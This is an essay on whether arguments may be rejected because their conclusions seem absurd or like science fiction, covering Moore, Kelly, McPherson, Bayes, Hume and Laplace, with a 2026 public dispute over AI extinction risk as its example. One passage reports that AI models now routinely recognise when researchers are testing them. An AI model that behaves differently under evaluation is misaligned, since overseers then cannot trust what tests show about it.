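# Whether an Argument May Be Rejected Because Its Conclusion Sounds Implausible or Like Science Fiction

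## What it means to reject an argument for its conclusion

People often follow an argument's reasoning, name no step that fails, and still reject the conclusion because it seems absurd or reminds them of science fiction. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is reasonable. Some defend it as good sense, at least where the conclusion contradicts something everybody knows. Other writers call it a bias, and say it has led experts to laugh at inventions and kept people from preparing for dangers. The question comes up in ethics, religion and physics, but the best-known current case is the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone.

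That claim reached a mass audience in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Others in the field had said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, has estimated 10% to 20%.

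President Trump called fears about AI a hoax on 14 September. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he told a hall of technology executives over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0% (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) called Anthropic's warning to investors "science-fictional" and compared the scenario to the Terminator films.

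Some of these replies deny more than the two researchers had claimed. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon said on CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, in a follow-up that appears in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. The worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising from systems that improve themselves. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that by "hoax" Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". But someone who puts extinction at 15% also thinks survival is far more likely than not, so Johnson's denial does not rebut that estimate. Huang's 0% comes closer to contradicting Hubinger's figure, though it covers only the years to 2030 and Hubinger's covers ten years.

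### Improbable, strange, or like a story

"It sounds like science fiction" can be a judgement of probability. Huang's estimate of 0% is one example, and the writer Cal Newport's view that superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all, is another.

It can also report a feeling. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* calls the Anthropic employees "far too weird" to act reasonably. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes a "very, very strange niche community" whose members trade personal estimates of doom, but then warns readers against reflexive disbelief. So a person can feel strongly that a view is strange without rejecting it.

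The complaint can also be that the conclusion resembles fiction. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Johnson telling the same reporters that "we've all seen this movie before". An essay in Persuasion, published before the September dispute, remarks that everyone knows the runaway-AI scenario because it is a "persistent trope of science fiction".

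Only the judgement of probability is about whether the claim is true. A feeling of strangeness is a fact about the listener, and a resemblance to science fiction is a fact about what novelists and film-makers have produced. Either might be evidence about the claim, but somebody has to explain why, and people who make the complaint rarely do. It is also odd to complain that a claim is both strange and like a film plot, since strange things are usually unfamiliar and the objection to a film plot is that it is too familiar.

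A claim's likeness to a film and the feeling that it is strange both depend on circumstances that have little to do with the argument. Trump's post described robots "marching into our Cities", while Coxon's thread described systems that can hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and did not mention marching robots, so some of the likeness to a film came from the retelling. The feeling of strangeness also wears off. Coxon's example, in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, is that AI models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them, which once seemed like science fiction.

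### Disbelieving, declining to examine, declining to act

In everyday talk, "rejecting" an argument can mean disbelieving its conclusion, declining to examine the argument, or declining to act on it. Much of the confusion about whether rejection is legitimate comes from failing to distinguish these.

Disbelieving a conclusion, declining to examine the argument for it, and declining to act on it are separate responses. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) interviewed an anonymous senior Democrat on a House committee who disbelieved Coxon ("I think he's wrong") and declined to examine the matter, thinking it "a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth. The lawmaker still acted, by supporting a new select committee on AI that would do the learning instead. The Republican leaders of the House gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing, which is a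 decision about the legislative calendar and requires no opinion about extinction. Newport disbelieves in the danger of superintelligence but still wants the government to intervene, because he thinks the pursuit of it makes the companies reckless.

Each response needs its own justification. Disbelief has to be based on the evidence. Whether to examine an argument depends on how long that would take and whether it is likely to bring the examiner nearer the truth. Whether to act depends on what is at stake and the downsides of acting. Axios offers the comparison of a plane with a one-in-ten risk of disaster, which almost nobody would accept. A traveller who refuses to board still believes that the plane will probably land. Disbelief is therefore a poor reason for doing nothing when someone is only 90% confident that the conclusion is false and the loss would be total if it were true. Someone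 may also accept a frightening conclusion and reasonably do nothing, if nothing they could do would help.

### Running an argument backwards

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. They call it sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. "All fish can sing, a trout is a fish, so a trout can sing" is valid but unsound. A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must accept that at least one premise is false, even if they cannot say which.

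The same piece of reasoning can then serve opposite ends. Gwern, in *One Man’s Modus Ponens*, collects dozens of cases, and one of them, slightly tidied, goes like this:

1. If it is wrong to kill and eat dogs, it is wrong to kill and eat pigs, which also suffer and are also intelligent.
2. It is wrong to kill and eat dogs.
3. So it is wrong to kill and eat pigs.

Someone who accepts both premises accepts the conclusion and gives up pork. This is modus ponens: A; if A then B; therefore B. But a reader who is quite sure there is nothing wrong with eating pork can keep line 1, deny line 3, and conclude that there is nothing wrong with eating dogs either. This is modus tollens: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. Both inferences are valid. Somebody else might deny line 1 because they find a difference between dogs and pigs that matters. Logic rules out only the combination of accepting lines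 1 and 2 and denying line 3, and it doesn't determine which of those three commitments to drop.

Someone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also doubt its premises, and the minimum amount of doubt can be calculated. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so a person's doubt about the conclusion should never exceed their doubts about the premises added together. Suppose an argument has three premises and a listener gives each a 90% chance of being true. Those doubts add up to 30 points, so the listener has to give the conclusion at least 70%. If the listener cannot give the conclusion more than 5%, their doubts about the premises must add up to at least 95 points, or about 32 points each if spread evenly. The listener therefore cannot consistently consider every premise nearly certain and the conclusion ridiculous. They have to become much less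 confident in at least one premise, but they can spread the doubt across all three without knowing which is false.

Sometimes one premise is clearly the most doubtful. The philosopher Derek Parfit assumed that fewer than one in a billion billion possible starting conditions would have produced a universe fit for life. He argued that God is a likelier explanation than coincidence, since even an atheist should not think God as improbable as that. William Flesch, whom Gwern quotes, replied that it is far more probable still that the cosmologists have made a mistake. Flesch accepts Parfit's inference but questions its least secure premise, the cosmologists' figure.

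In a book on paradoxes, Gary Drescher distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means showing that a particular step fails or that a premise is false. A firm rebuttal has to do both, because a counterargument doesn't identify the flaw in the original argument, and the conclusion of a flawed argument may still be true for some other reason. People who reject an argument purely for its conclusion have at best countered it.

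By this measure, the September critics used rather similar language but were doing quite different things. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, speaks of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" but also attacks a specific step in the argument. Marcus argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would still need some way to annihilate the entire species, and has never seen the doomsayers treat that part with any sophistication. Newport says "fairy tale" but also says that nobody knows how to build the thing. The Persuasion essay says "preposterous" but also disputes that intelligence is a measurable quantity and that self-improvement could continue without limit. All three still contain an objection to assess if the rude words are removed. With "hoax" removed, the posts reproduced in Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like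 nuclear weapons controls* offer little about the danger itself beyond a comparison with other things that Trump considers hoaxes.

### Contradictory, odd, or hard to imagine

Running an argument backwards looks a lot like reductio ad absurdum ("reduction to absurdity"), and people who reject a conclusion as absurd sometimes borrow the name. In a strict reductio, one assumes the denial of what one wants to prove and then derives a contradiction, that is, some sentence together with its negation, as Milne Publishing's *Part I*, a chapter of a logic textbook, explains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* gives a short example. Take a number x that is not 0, and suppose that x ÷ 0 is some definite quantity Q. Then x = 0 × Q. But 0 times anything is 0, so x = 0, which contradicts the fact that x is not 0. The supposition must therefore be rejected, however anyone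 feels about it.

The encyclopedia's entry also includes looser uses, in which the consequence is merely false or implausible ("if that's so, then I'm a monkey's uncle"). Logicians usually mean the strict form, which is the only one that settles the matter without relying on anyone's judgment of what is likely.

Two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, again in Gwern's collection, show how easy it is to mistake strangeness for contradiction. If the square root of 2 is a fraction, a few lines of algebra produce a whole number that is both even and odd. If −1 has a square root, a few lines of algebra produce a number that is neither positive, negative nor zero. The two results look about equally strange. Mathematicians reject the fraction because no whole number can be both even and odd. They keep the square root of −1, which they call i, because it conflicts only with the assumption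 that every number has a place on the ordinary number line, and they found they could give that assumption up. The result had seemed contradictory because people had not noticed they were making the assumption. Human extinction is not contradictory in the strict sense either, since most species that have ever lived are extinct.

The argument from incredulity, "I cannot imagine how this could be true, so it is false," is weaker than either form of reductio. Someone who runs an argument backwards claims to know that its conclusion is false, and can be asked how they know. An argument from incredulity offers only the speaker's failure to imagine something, which may have more to do with how much they know about the subject than with whether the conclusion is true. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* asked several experts how software could physically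 kill 8.3 billion people, which is a fair request for a mechanism. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University gave a reason for doubt, saying that assembling a virus depends on getting the sequence, the temperature and the order of steps right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Biologists can check that claim, which they could not do if he had said only that he couldn't picture it happening.

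### Putting numbers on implausibility

Most conclusions that people call absurd are just unlikely, not contradictory or known to be false. We can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much an argument or a piece of evidence should change how likely we consider a conclusion. The rule is simplest when written in odds, which express a chance as a ratio, so a 20% chance is 1 to 4.

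new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express the prior probability, which is how likely someone judges the claim to be before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the odds of a house fire on any given evening are 1 to 10,000, and a smoke alarm sounds in 95% of fires and on 0.5% of evenings without one, usually because of cooking. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 0.5, or 190. When the alarm sounds, the odds of a fire therefore rise 190-fold, to 190 to 10,000, but the chance of one is still only a little under 2%. Then a neighbour calls to say she can see flames. If such a call is 1,000 times more probable with a fire than without, and doesn't depend on the alarm, the odds rise to 19 to 1, a 95% chance.

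The example again shows the difference between kinds of rejection. If the chance of a fire is 2%, the householder is right to believe there isn't one, but would be foolish not to get up and look.

The rule also shows how two reasonable people can hear the same argument and still disagree widely about its conclusion. Suppose both give the argument a likelihood ratio of 50. One starts at odds of 1 to 100 in favour of the conclusion and ends at 1 to 2, which is a live possibility. The other starts at 1 to 1,000,000 and ends at 1 to 20,000. They agree about how strong the argument is and disagree only about the prior. No evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Huang's "0% chance", taken literally, is such a prior. Huang probably meant only that the chance is too small to bother with, but then it is above zero, and one can ask how large it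 is.

The main positions differ over whether an implausible conclusion entitles a person to disbelieve an argument, to decline to examine it, or to decline to act on it. On the Moorean view, named after the English philosopher G. E. Moore, one may reject an argument when its conclusion is more certainly false than its premises are certainly true. A more moderate view is that the more improbable a claim is to begin with, the stronger the evidence it needs. Some writers hold that a person may decline an argument without finding its flaw, because clever people can argue convincingly for almost anything. When it comes to action, critics of speculative risk claims (claims that a technology not yet built or not yet mature could cause a harm with no close precedent) put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from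 its real problems*, objects that Hubinger's number seems plucked out of thin air, and Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls such forecasts prophecies. Other writers dispute much of this because they think that seeming absurd is a poor guide to the future. They criticise reliance on the "absurdity heuristic", the habit of treating a claim's surface strangeness as evidence that it is false.

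## The view that a certain enough denial defeats any argument

The Moorean view is the boldest defence of rejecting an argument because of its conclusion. In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) set out to prove that things exist outside our minds. He held up one hand, said "Here is one hand", held up the other, and concluded that at least two such things exist.

Many readers take this as an answer to the radical sceptic, who holds that nobody knows anything about the external world. Doulas, in *Moore’s Fourth Condition*, draws on archival evidence to argue that Moore was answering a kind of idealist instead (roughly, someone who thinks that reality depends on minds). Moore did take on a sceptical argument in another essay, "Four Forms of Scepticism". He attributed the argument to Bertrand Russell and used a pencil as his example:

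1. I do not know immediately that this is a pencil.
2. It does not follow logically from anything I do know immediately.
3. If both of those are true, my belief that it is a pencil rests on analogy or induction.
4. Nothing that rests on analogy or induction is certain knowledge.
5. So I do not know for certain that this is a pencil.

Moore accepted the first three lines, but he wrote that he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of Russell's four assumptions was true, "let alone all four". McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, points out that Moore only compares two degrees of certainty and does not explain what is wrong with Russell's reasoning.

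Someone who is certain that a conclusion is false does not have to identify the false premise, since he can know that one of the premises is false without knowing which. Anyone who reads a page of algebra ending in "1 = 2" knows the page contains a mistake before finding it. It would be silly to believe that 1 equals 2 in the meantime, or even to keep an open mind about it.

The usual definition comes from the American philosopher David Lewis. In "Elusive Knowledge" (1996), he described a Moorean fact as something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument to the contrary. His example was that we know a lot. A reader's comment on the blog Leiter Reports (2024) lists other things Lewis counted as common sense, including that no truths are also false, that time and consciousness are real, and that there are people.

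Lewis's own most famous theory also met with disbelief. It holds that there are many worlds of the same kind as ours, which differ only in what goes on in them. DeRosset's (2023) course handout *On the Plurality of Worlds* gives the example that donkeys could have talked, so on this theory there is a world where donkeys do talk. Other philosophers often responded with what Lewis called the incredulous stare, which Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes as a look of sheer disbelief without any substantive counterargument. Overcoming Bias' *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* complains that his opponents are reduced to saying "just because". Lewis agreed that the clash with common sense was a serious disadvantage of the theory, but thought that the theory explained enough to outweigh it. He could consistently say this and still believe in Moorean facts, because people have far better grounds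 for thinking that they have hands than for thinking that there are no other worlds, which nobody has been able to check.

### How much doubt the premises must take

However sure Moore is about the pencil, he cannot keep all his confidence in Russell's assumptions. The limit comes from the rule about adding up doubts, whose importance for valid arguments Ernest Adams first recognised, according to Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. If a claim's improbability is the probability that it is false, the rule is:

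improbability of conclusion ≤ improbability of premise 1 + … + improbability of premise *n*

Edgington's proof starts with an argument that has a single premise, such as "it's square, so it has four sides". The conclusion is true whenever the premise is true, and perhaps at other times too, so it must be at least as probable as the premise. An argument with several premises works the same way if we join them with "and" to make one long premise. Edgington then has to find how improbable that long premise can be.

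Edgington illustrates this with a matchbox 1 unit long and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, which have to lie lengthwise in the box. End to end they would measure 1.7 units, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. That probability is at least 70%, so the probability that at least one premise is false is at most 30%, the sum of 10% for one premise and 20% for the other. Another premise can be added by treating the pair as a single premise and repeating the step.

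Suppose someone gives each of Russell's four assumptions a 95% chance of being true. He must then give at least 80% to the conclusion that he does not know for certain that it is a pencil. If he finds this conclusion ridiculous and gives it only 5%, his doubts about the four assumptions must average about 24 points. If he keeps the first three at 95%, they supply only 15 of the 95 points of doubt he needs, so he can give the fourth no more than 20%.

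Someone who doubts each premise by 24 percentage points still gives it a 76% chance of being true, so they can consistently think every premise more likely true than false and be almost sure that the conclusion is false. This works only if two premises are hardly ever false together. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four premises are true is the product of their separate chances, so the person has to doubt each premise by about 53 points.

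Under this rule, a long argument can leave more doubt about its conclusion. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that when an argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's improbability can be as high as the sum of the premises' improbabilities. With twenty premises at 95% each, the conclusion may have no chance of being true. An argument is safer if its conclusion still follows when some premises are false. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone survey that they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are, since one wrong answer could make that false, but reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are.

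Someone who starts out 95% confident in each of four premises and 5% confident in the conclusion therefore has to change something. He can lower his confidence in each premise to 76%, raise his confidence in the conclusion to 80%, or do some of both, with each premise at 85% and the conclusion at 40%. All three are consistent, and probability theory gives no reason to prefer one over the others. A Moorean needs some other reason for lowering his confidence in the premises.

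### Whether the reply is dogmatic

In *Common Sense as Evidence*, Kelly (2008) supports this view by arguing that what we already know is evidence, and that we should use all the evidence we have. Some of a detective's evidence might be enough on its own to convict Colonel Mustard, but the detective should not accuse him if the rest points to Professor Plum. Similarly, people who know that there are tables should count this against a theory on which there are none. Descartes advised philosophers to set aside their ordinary opinions until they had proved them. Kelly thinks that doing so throws away evidence.

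Kelly mostly argues with people he calls Moderates. They agree that we know there are tables, but they think it is cheating to reject a theory because it implies there are none. Kelly finds this position awkward. If we know that there are tables, and can see that the theory implies there are none, then we seem able to know that the theory is false.

One worry is that this would let people ignore any evidence they disliked. Kelly answers with two cases. In the first, he tosses a coin until he knows that it is fair, and then it starts landing heads again and again. He would be dogmatic to dismiss these tosses as misleading, because after enough of them he no longer knows that the coin is fair. In the second, a true story, his family keeps getting mail for a Frederick Jacobs, whom none of them has ever met. A passer-by who looked in the mailbox would have evidence that Jacobs lived there. Kelly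 rightly dismisses this evidence at once, because he still knows who lives in his house. So the Moorean reply works only if the person still knows the ordinary fact after hearing the argument. Kelly admits that a prejudice can feel just like knowledge, and that people overestimate what they know far more often than they underestimate it.

Kelly also admits that the reply is useless for persuading the other side. A philosopher who denies that there are tables will not change her mind because someone points at one. But he thinks deciding what to believe is a different task from persuading an opponent. If evidence counted only when the opponent accepted it, a sceptic who rejected all evidence would leave everyone else with none.

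In an earlier paper, "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision" (2005), Kelly noted that philosophers often give up a general principle because of one clear counterexample. The sceptic's argument depends on a general principle about knowledge or evidence, and anyone who accepts that principle must give up thousands of particular judgements, such as that they know they have hands. Kelly argued that if one counterexample can defeat a principle, these thousands ought to defeat the sceptic's.

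### Where the certainty comes from

Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, replies that thousands of judgements can all be wrong for the same reason. Her example is a gambler who thinks tails is due after every run of heads. He then learns the principle that independent tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to land heads. The principle conflicts with a great many of his judgements, but he should keep it and drop them, because they all come from one confusion.

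Rinard also denies that we should always keep whichever claim seems more obvious at first. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and much less obvious that two collections are the same size whenever their members can be paired off with none left over. These claims conflict, because each positive whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on). On reflection, we should keep the less obvious claim.

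In both of Rinard's examples, somebody can explain the mistake. The sceptic claims to have an explanation too: most people have never considered that they might be brains in vats, fed false experiences by scientists. Rinard thinks most philosophers would agree that somebody who has just learned of such possibilities should stop thinking he is justified in being *certain* that there is a book on the table. Most would still say that he *knows* there is a book there, and Rinard challenges them to explain the difference.

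McPherson's question is why the Moorean reply should have any force at all. Confidence alone cannot be the answer, since people are often confident because of wishful thinking. McPherson imagines a believer in astrology whom no new information would sway, and who would have to give up his entire body of astrological beliefs if astrology were false. A Moorean defence of astrology should still fail. So McPherson looks for indirect evidence about which of two conflicting claims has better support. When two people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, they can reasonably go with the one they both know is better at sums, without finding the other's mistake. McPherson suggests asking five things about a conflict between common sense and an argument:

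1. Which are we more confident of?
2. Do people who have never studied philosophy accept the argument's conclusion?
3. How many of our other beliefs, and how many different kinds, would we have to give up if we accepted it?
4. Which fits better with our best ways of finding things out, such as perception and science?
5. Can anyone give a credible explanation of why the common-sense belief would seem true even if it were false?

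"I have hands" is a very strong reply to the sceptic, because hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts the external world, and giving it up would mean giving up nearly everything we believe, including science. Someone who hears that a brick is mostly empty space, raps it with his knuckles, and concludes that physics is mistaken may be just as confident. But he would have to give up only his beliefs about solidity, and science contradicts him. His mistake is also easy to explain, since he has confused having no visible holes with having no empty space inside. McPherson adds that in the seventeenth century it may have been reasonable to treat the solidity of a granite slab as a Moorean fact, because there was no physical theory to weigh against it. So whether something counts as a Moorean fact depends partly on the argument against it.

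McPherson doubts that the reply works in ethics. Nearly everyone is sure that it is wrong to torture innocent children for fun, and one might reject on that ground alone the theory that nothing is morally wrong. But someone who accepted the theory could keep most of their beliefs about the world, and many credible (though disputed) explanations treat moral beliefs as products of emotion, self-interest or social pressure. McPherson concludes only that opponents of the theory should find the faults in the arguments for it, and he thinks good rebuttals are available.

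The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects instead that on some questions every available answer is bizarre. His main example is the nature of the mind. If minds are purely material, he has argued, then the United States is probably conscious, since it is also a complex material system that takes in information and responds to it. If minds are immaterial souls, we have to explain which animals have them and how a soul moves a body. If only minds exist, mountains are somehow mental. Schwitzgebel thinks common sense is itself inconsistent about such things, so any theory worked out in enough detail must contradict it somewhere. Anyone who rejected every bizarre theory of the mind would therefore reject the true one too. The objection doesn't threaten Moore's certainty that he has two hands, because that answer isn't bizarre. But it does mean that one should check whether the alternatives are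 less bizarre before rejecting a conclusion as bizarre.

### Surprising predictions

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that science has overturned some common-sense beliefs, such as the belief that the Earth is flat. Kelly thinks that a hard core of common sense does not change, including the belief that many people have lived on the Earth. But he also thinks that science can challenge common sense more seriously than philosophy can. His deeper reason is that a scientific theory that seems surely false can predict something nobody expects, and even people with no sympathy for the theory can check the prediction.

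A famous case, though not one that Kelly uses, is Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave, submitted to the French Academy of Sciences in 1818. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small round disc's shadow. He thought this absurd and offered it as a refutation. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. By Bayes' rule, if the spot was 100,000 times more probable if the theory was true than if it was false, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 100 to 1 in the theory's favour. Someone in Poisson's position could accept this without changing how he reasoned. Even before the experiment, he could have agreed that the spot would be strong evidence for Fresnel if it appeared, while being sure that it wouldn't.

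Speculative philosophy has nothing like this. According to one theory by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, there are no chairs, but as Kelly remarks, we will not confirm it by waking up tomorrow to find our chairs missing. The world would look the same whether the theory was true or false. Its defenders can offer only an argument, and how far we should trust it depends partly on how sure we already are that there are chairs.

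Rinard replies that the scientists need philosophy too. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, two events can happen at the same time for one observer and at different times for another, and neither observer is mistaken. This contradicts common sense. In the rival neo-Lorentzian theory, one point of view is always the correct one. The two theories predict exactly the same observations, so no experiment could decide between them. Most physicists choose Einstein's because it is simpler. They must therefore be more confident in the philosophical claim that we should prefer simpler theories than in the common-sense claim that two events either are or are not simultaneous, regardless of the observer. If one philosophical claim can outweigh common sense, Rinard argues, an argument made up entirely of such claims could too. Rinard adds that scientists' assumptions can be justified without science's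 record of success, because the very first scientist, who had no such record behind her, could still have been justified in preferring the simpler theory if she had the right evidence.

Rinard is right that observation is not enough by itself, but without the observations physicists would have had little reason to abandon the older physics and choose between these two theories. Her best case against the hard core of common sense also depends on predictions. Suppose you wake up to find a line of text running across the bottom of your vision. You read that you are a brain in a vat, followed by predictions of all sorts of experiences, every one of which you then have. Rinard thinks you should believe the text and stop believing that you have hands. If she is right, evidence could undermine even Moore's belief that he has hands, and we can be so sure of such beliefs partly because nothing like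 this has ever happened.

### Hands or folk physics

Suppose someone answers Hubinger's warning about AI as Moore answered Russell, by saying that AI will obviously not kill everyone, so there must be a mistake in the argument that it might. If the argument is valid, the reply is valid too. But by McPherson's tests, "AI will not kill everyone" is a much weaker starting point than "I have hands". People who know the subject, such as Huang and Hinton, disagree about it. Somebody who came to believe the warning could keep nearly all their beliefs about physics, biology, history and their own hands. Unlike the sceptic about the external world, who casts doubt on perception and science, a forecaster has to rely on both. The denial could also seem obvious even if it were false, because people tend to expect the future to be like the past they remember. And none of Lewis's examples of common sense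 is about the future.

The denial may still be very probable, but that alone doesn't make it a Moorean fact. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose. But if she reads in a newspaper that her number has won, she will probably believe it, whereas she would not believe the same newspaper if it said she had no hands. Her confidence about the ticket rested only on the odds, and one ordinary piece of evidence was enough to change it. Confidence that a new technology will not cause a disaster also often rests on the odds, because such disasters are rare.

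Some forecasts do deserve a Moorean reply. If a company promises to sell a perpetual-motion machine next year, we can dismiss the promise without finding the error in the blueprints, because the machine would violate the conservation of energy, a law that physicists have tested for well over a century. Somebody who only feels that machines don't do that sort of thing has much weaker grounds for dismissing a forecast.

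Forecasts about technology can also be confirmed as Kelly describes. If the forecast is human extinction, it is no use waiting for it to come true, so the evidence has to come from what the same theory predicts will happen earlier. A correct prediction is strong evidence only if people who reject the forecast thought it unlikely. A forecaster who predicts that computers will get faster earns almost no credit, because everybody expected that. So anyone who finds a forecast absurd should work out, as Poisson did, what else would happen if the theory behind it were true, and then check whether it happens.

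## The view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

A Moorean reply works only against a conclusion that is almost certainly false. For conclusions that are merely improbable, people usually quote a milder rule, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the rule in 1979, in a book that discussed levitation, visits by alien spacecraft, and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles, and above all to the philosopher David Hume.

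### Miracles and urns

Hume argues in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we believe witnesses because experience has shown that what people report is usually true. But experience also teaches us which events are usual. When a witness reports something we have hardly ever seen, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of events. Hume says we should go with the stronger of the two, but with less confidence than if there were no conflict. A miracle is the extreme case because it breaks a law of nature, which all our experience supports. Hume concludes that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is more likely that this happened or that the person is lying or mistaken.

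Hume adds that people enjoy stories of marvels and like repeating them. He says that whenever two young people of equal rank meet twice in the country, the whole neighbourhood says they will marry. Sensible people wait for confirmation, because the rumour would have spread whether or not it was true.

Hume did not think that a claim's absurdity excused anyone from looking into the facts. He tells the story of the false prophet Alexander, who started out among credulous people in a remote region and ended up influencing the emperor Marcus Aurelius. Hume partly blames the learned for his success, because they were content to laugh at the imposture and never found out the facts that would have refuted it.

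In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Laplace gave a mathematical version of Hume's weighing of evidence in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He called an event extraordinary if it belongs to a class with very few members. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls is therefore extraordinary, while drawing number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers is ordinary, though just as improbable. Nothing sets that number apart from the others.

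Laplace's chapter on testimony shows why this matters. Suppose a witness tells the truth nine times in ten. Someone draws one of 1,000 numbered tickets, and the witness says it was number 79. There is a 90% chance that the witness is right. Now suppose someone draws a ball from an urn holding 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness says it was white. The chance that the witness is right is 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%.

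The two events were equally improbable and the witness was equally honest, so the difference must come from the lies available to him. Someone lying about the ticket has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would hardly ever pick 79, whereas someone lying about a black ball can only say it was white. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991 for the report about the ticket and 9 for the report about the ball. Laplace adds that if the witness had a stake in number 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the chance that he was telling the truth would drop from 90% to 7.5%.

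Suppose that a million people hold one lottery ticket each, and that a newspaper which gets the winner wrong once in 10,000 times reports that Smith has won. We should believe the report, even though Smith was a hundred times less likely to win than the newspaper was to make a mistake. For the report to be false, the newspaper must have made a mistake *and* have named Smith out of all the losers, and the chance of both is about one in 10 billion. Smith's chance of winning was one in a million, so the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that the report is true. A crude reading of Hume would have us reject this report, and by the same reasoning we could never believe any lottery result.

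The lottery example is consistent with Hume's maxim, because it would be stranger for the report to be false than for Smith to have won. But it contradicts his other claim, that testimony gets weaker in proportion to how unusual the event is. A report of an unusual event is weak evidence only if it is also the sort of thing people would say even if it weren't true. Miracle stories often are, for the reasons Hume gave, so the lottery example gives us little reason to believe them.

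Richard Price published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability and wrote roughly half of it. He did this work partly to refute Hume on miracles, according to Stigler (2018) in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*. Owen (1987), in *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities*, interprets their disagreement as one about whether an event's prior probability should affect how much we trust a report of it. Owen distinguishes the reliability of a witness (how probable the report is if the event happened) from the credibility of the testimony (how probable the event is, given the report). Hume was right that a reliable witness's testimony can still have low credibility.

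### What a low prior calls for

The modern wording comes from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who wrote in 1975 that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. Sagan borrowed the phrase and used it on television in 1980, according to the essay *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* Sagan didn't define "extraordinary", but Truzzi later explained that it meant unexpected, and conceded that what people expect depends on their background.

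Bayes' rule makes this principle more exact. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Such evidence needn't be dramatic or expensive. For example, the home-delivered newspaper that named Smith was extraordinary evidence in this sense.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients at a clinic has a disease, and a positive test is 100 times more likely in someone who has it than in someone who doesn't. The odds that a patient has the disease are 1 to 999 before the test and 100 to 999 after a positive result. That is a chance of about 9%, so the patient still probably doesn't have the disease.

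A doctor who told her that she had the disease would be ignoring the prior, but throwing the result away because she was still probably healthy would be a worse mistake. If a second, independent test of the same quality is also positive, the odds that she has the disease rise to 10,000 to 999, a probability of about 91%. Someone who discards every piece of evidence that isn't decisive on its own would still put her chance at 1 in 1,000 after both tests, and after twenty more like them. A low prior is a good reason to ask for a high likelihood ratio, but never a reason to ignore evidence.

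Laplace reasoned in much this way about a hundred dice that all land on the same face. He would not believe a man who said he had thrown them, but he would accept it if he had seen it himself, checked the circumstances carefully and consulted other witnesses. Sagan also wanted people to investigate extraordinary claims, and Deming quotes him as saying that scientists' opposition to novelty was "as much a problem as public gullibility".

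People can also abuse the rule. In *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, So8res (2016) points out that people often demand extraordinary evidence for ordinary claims they would rather not believe.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

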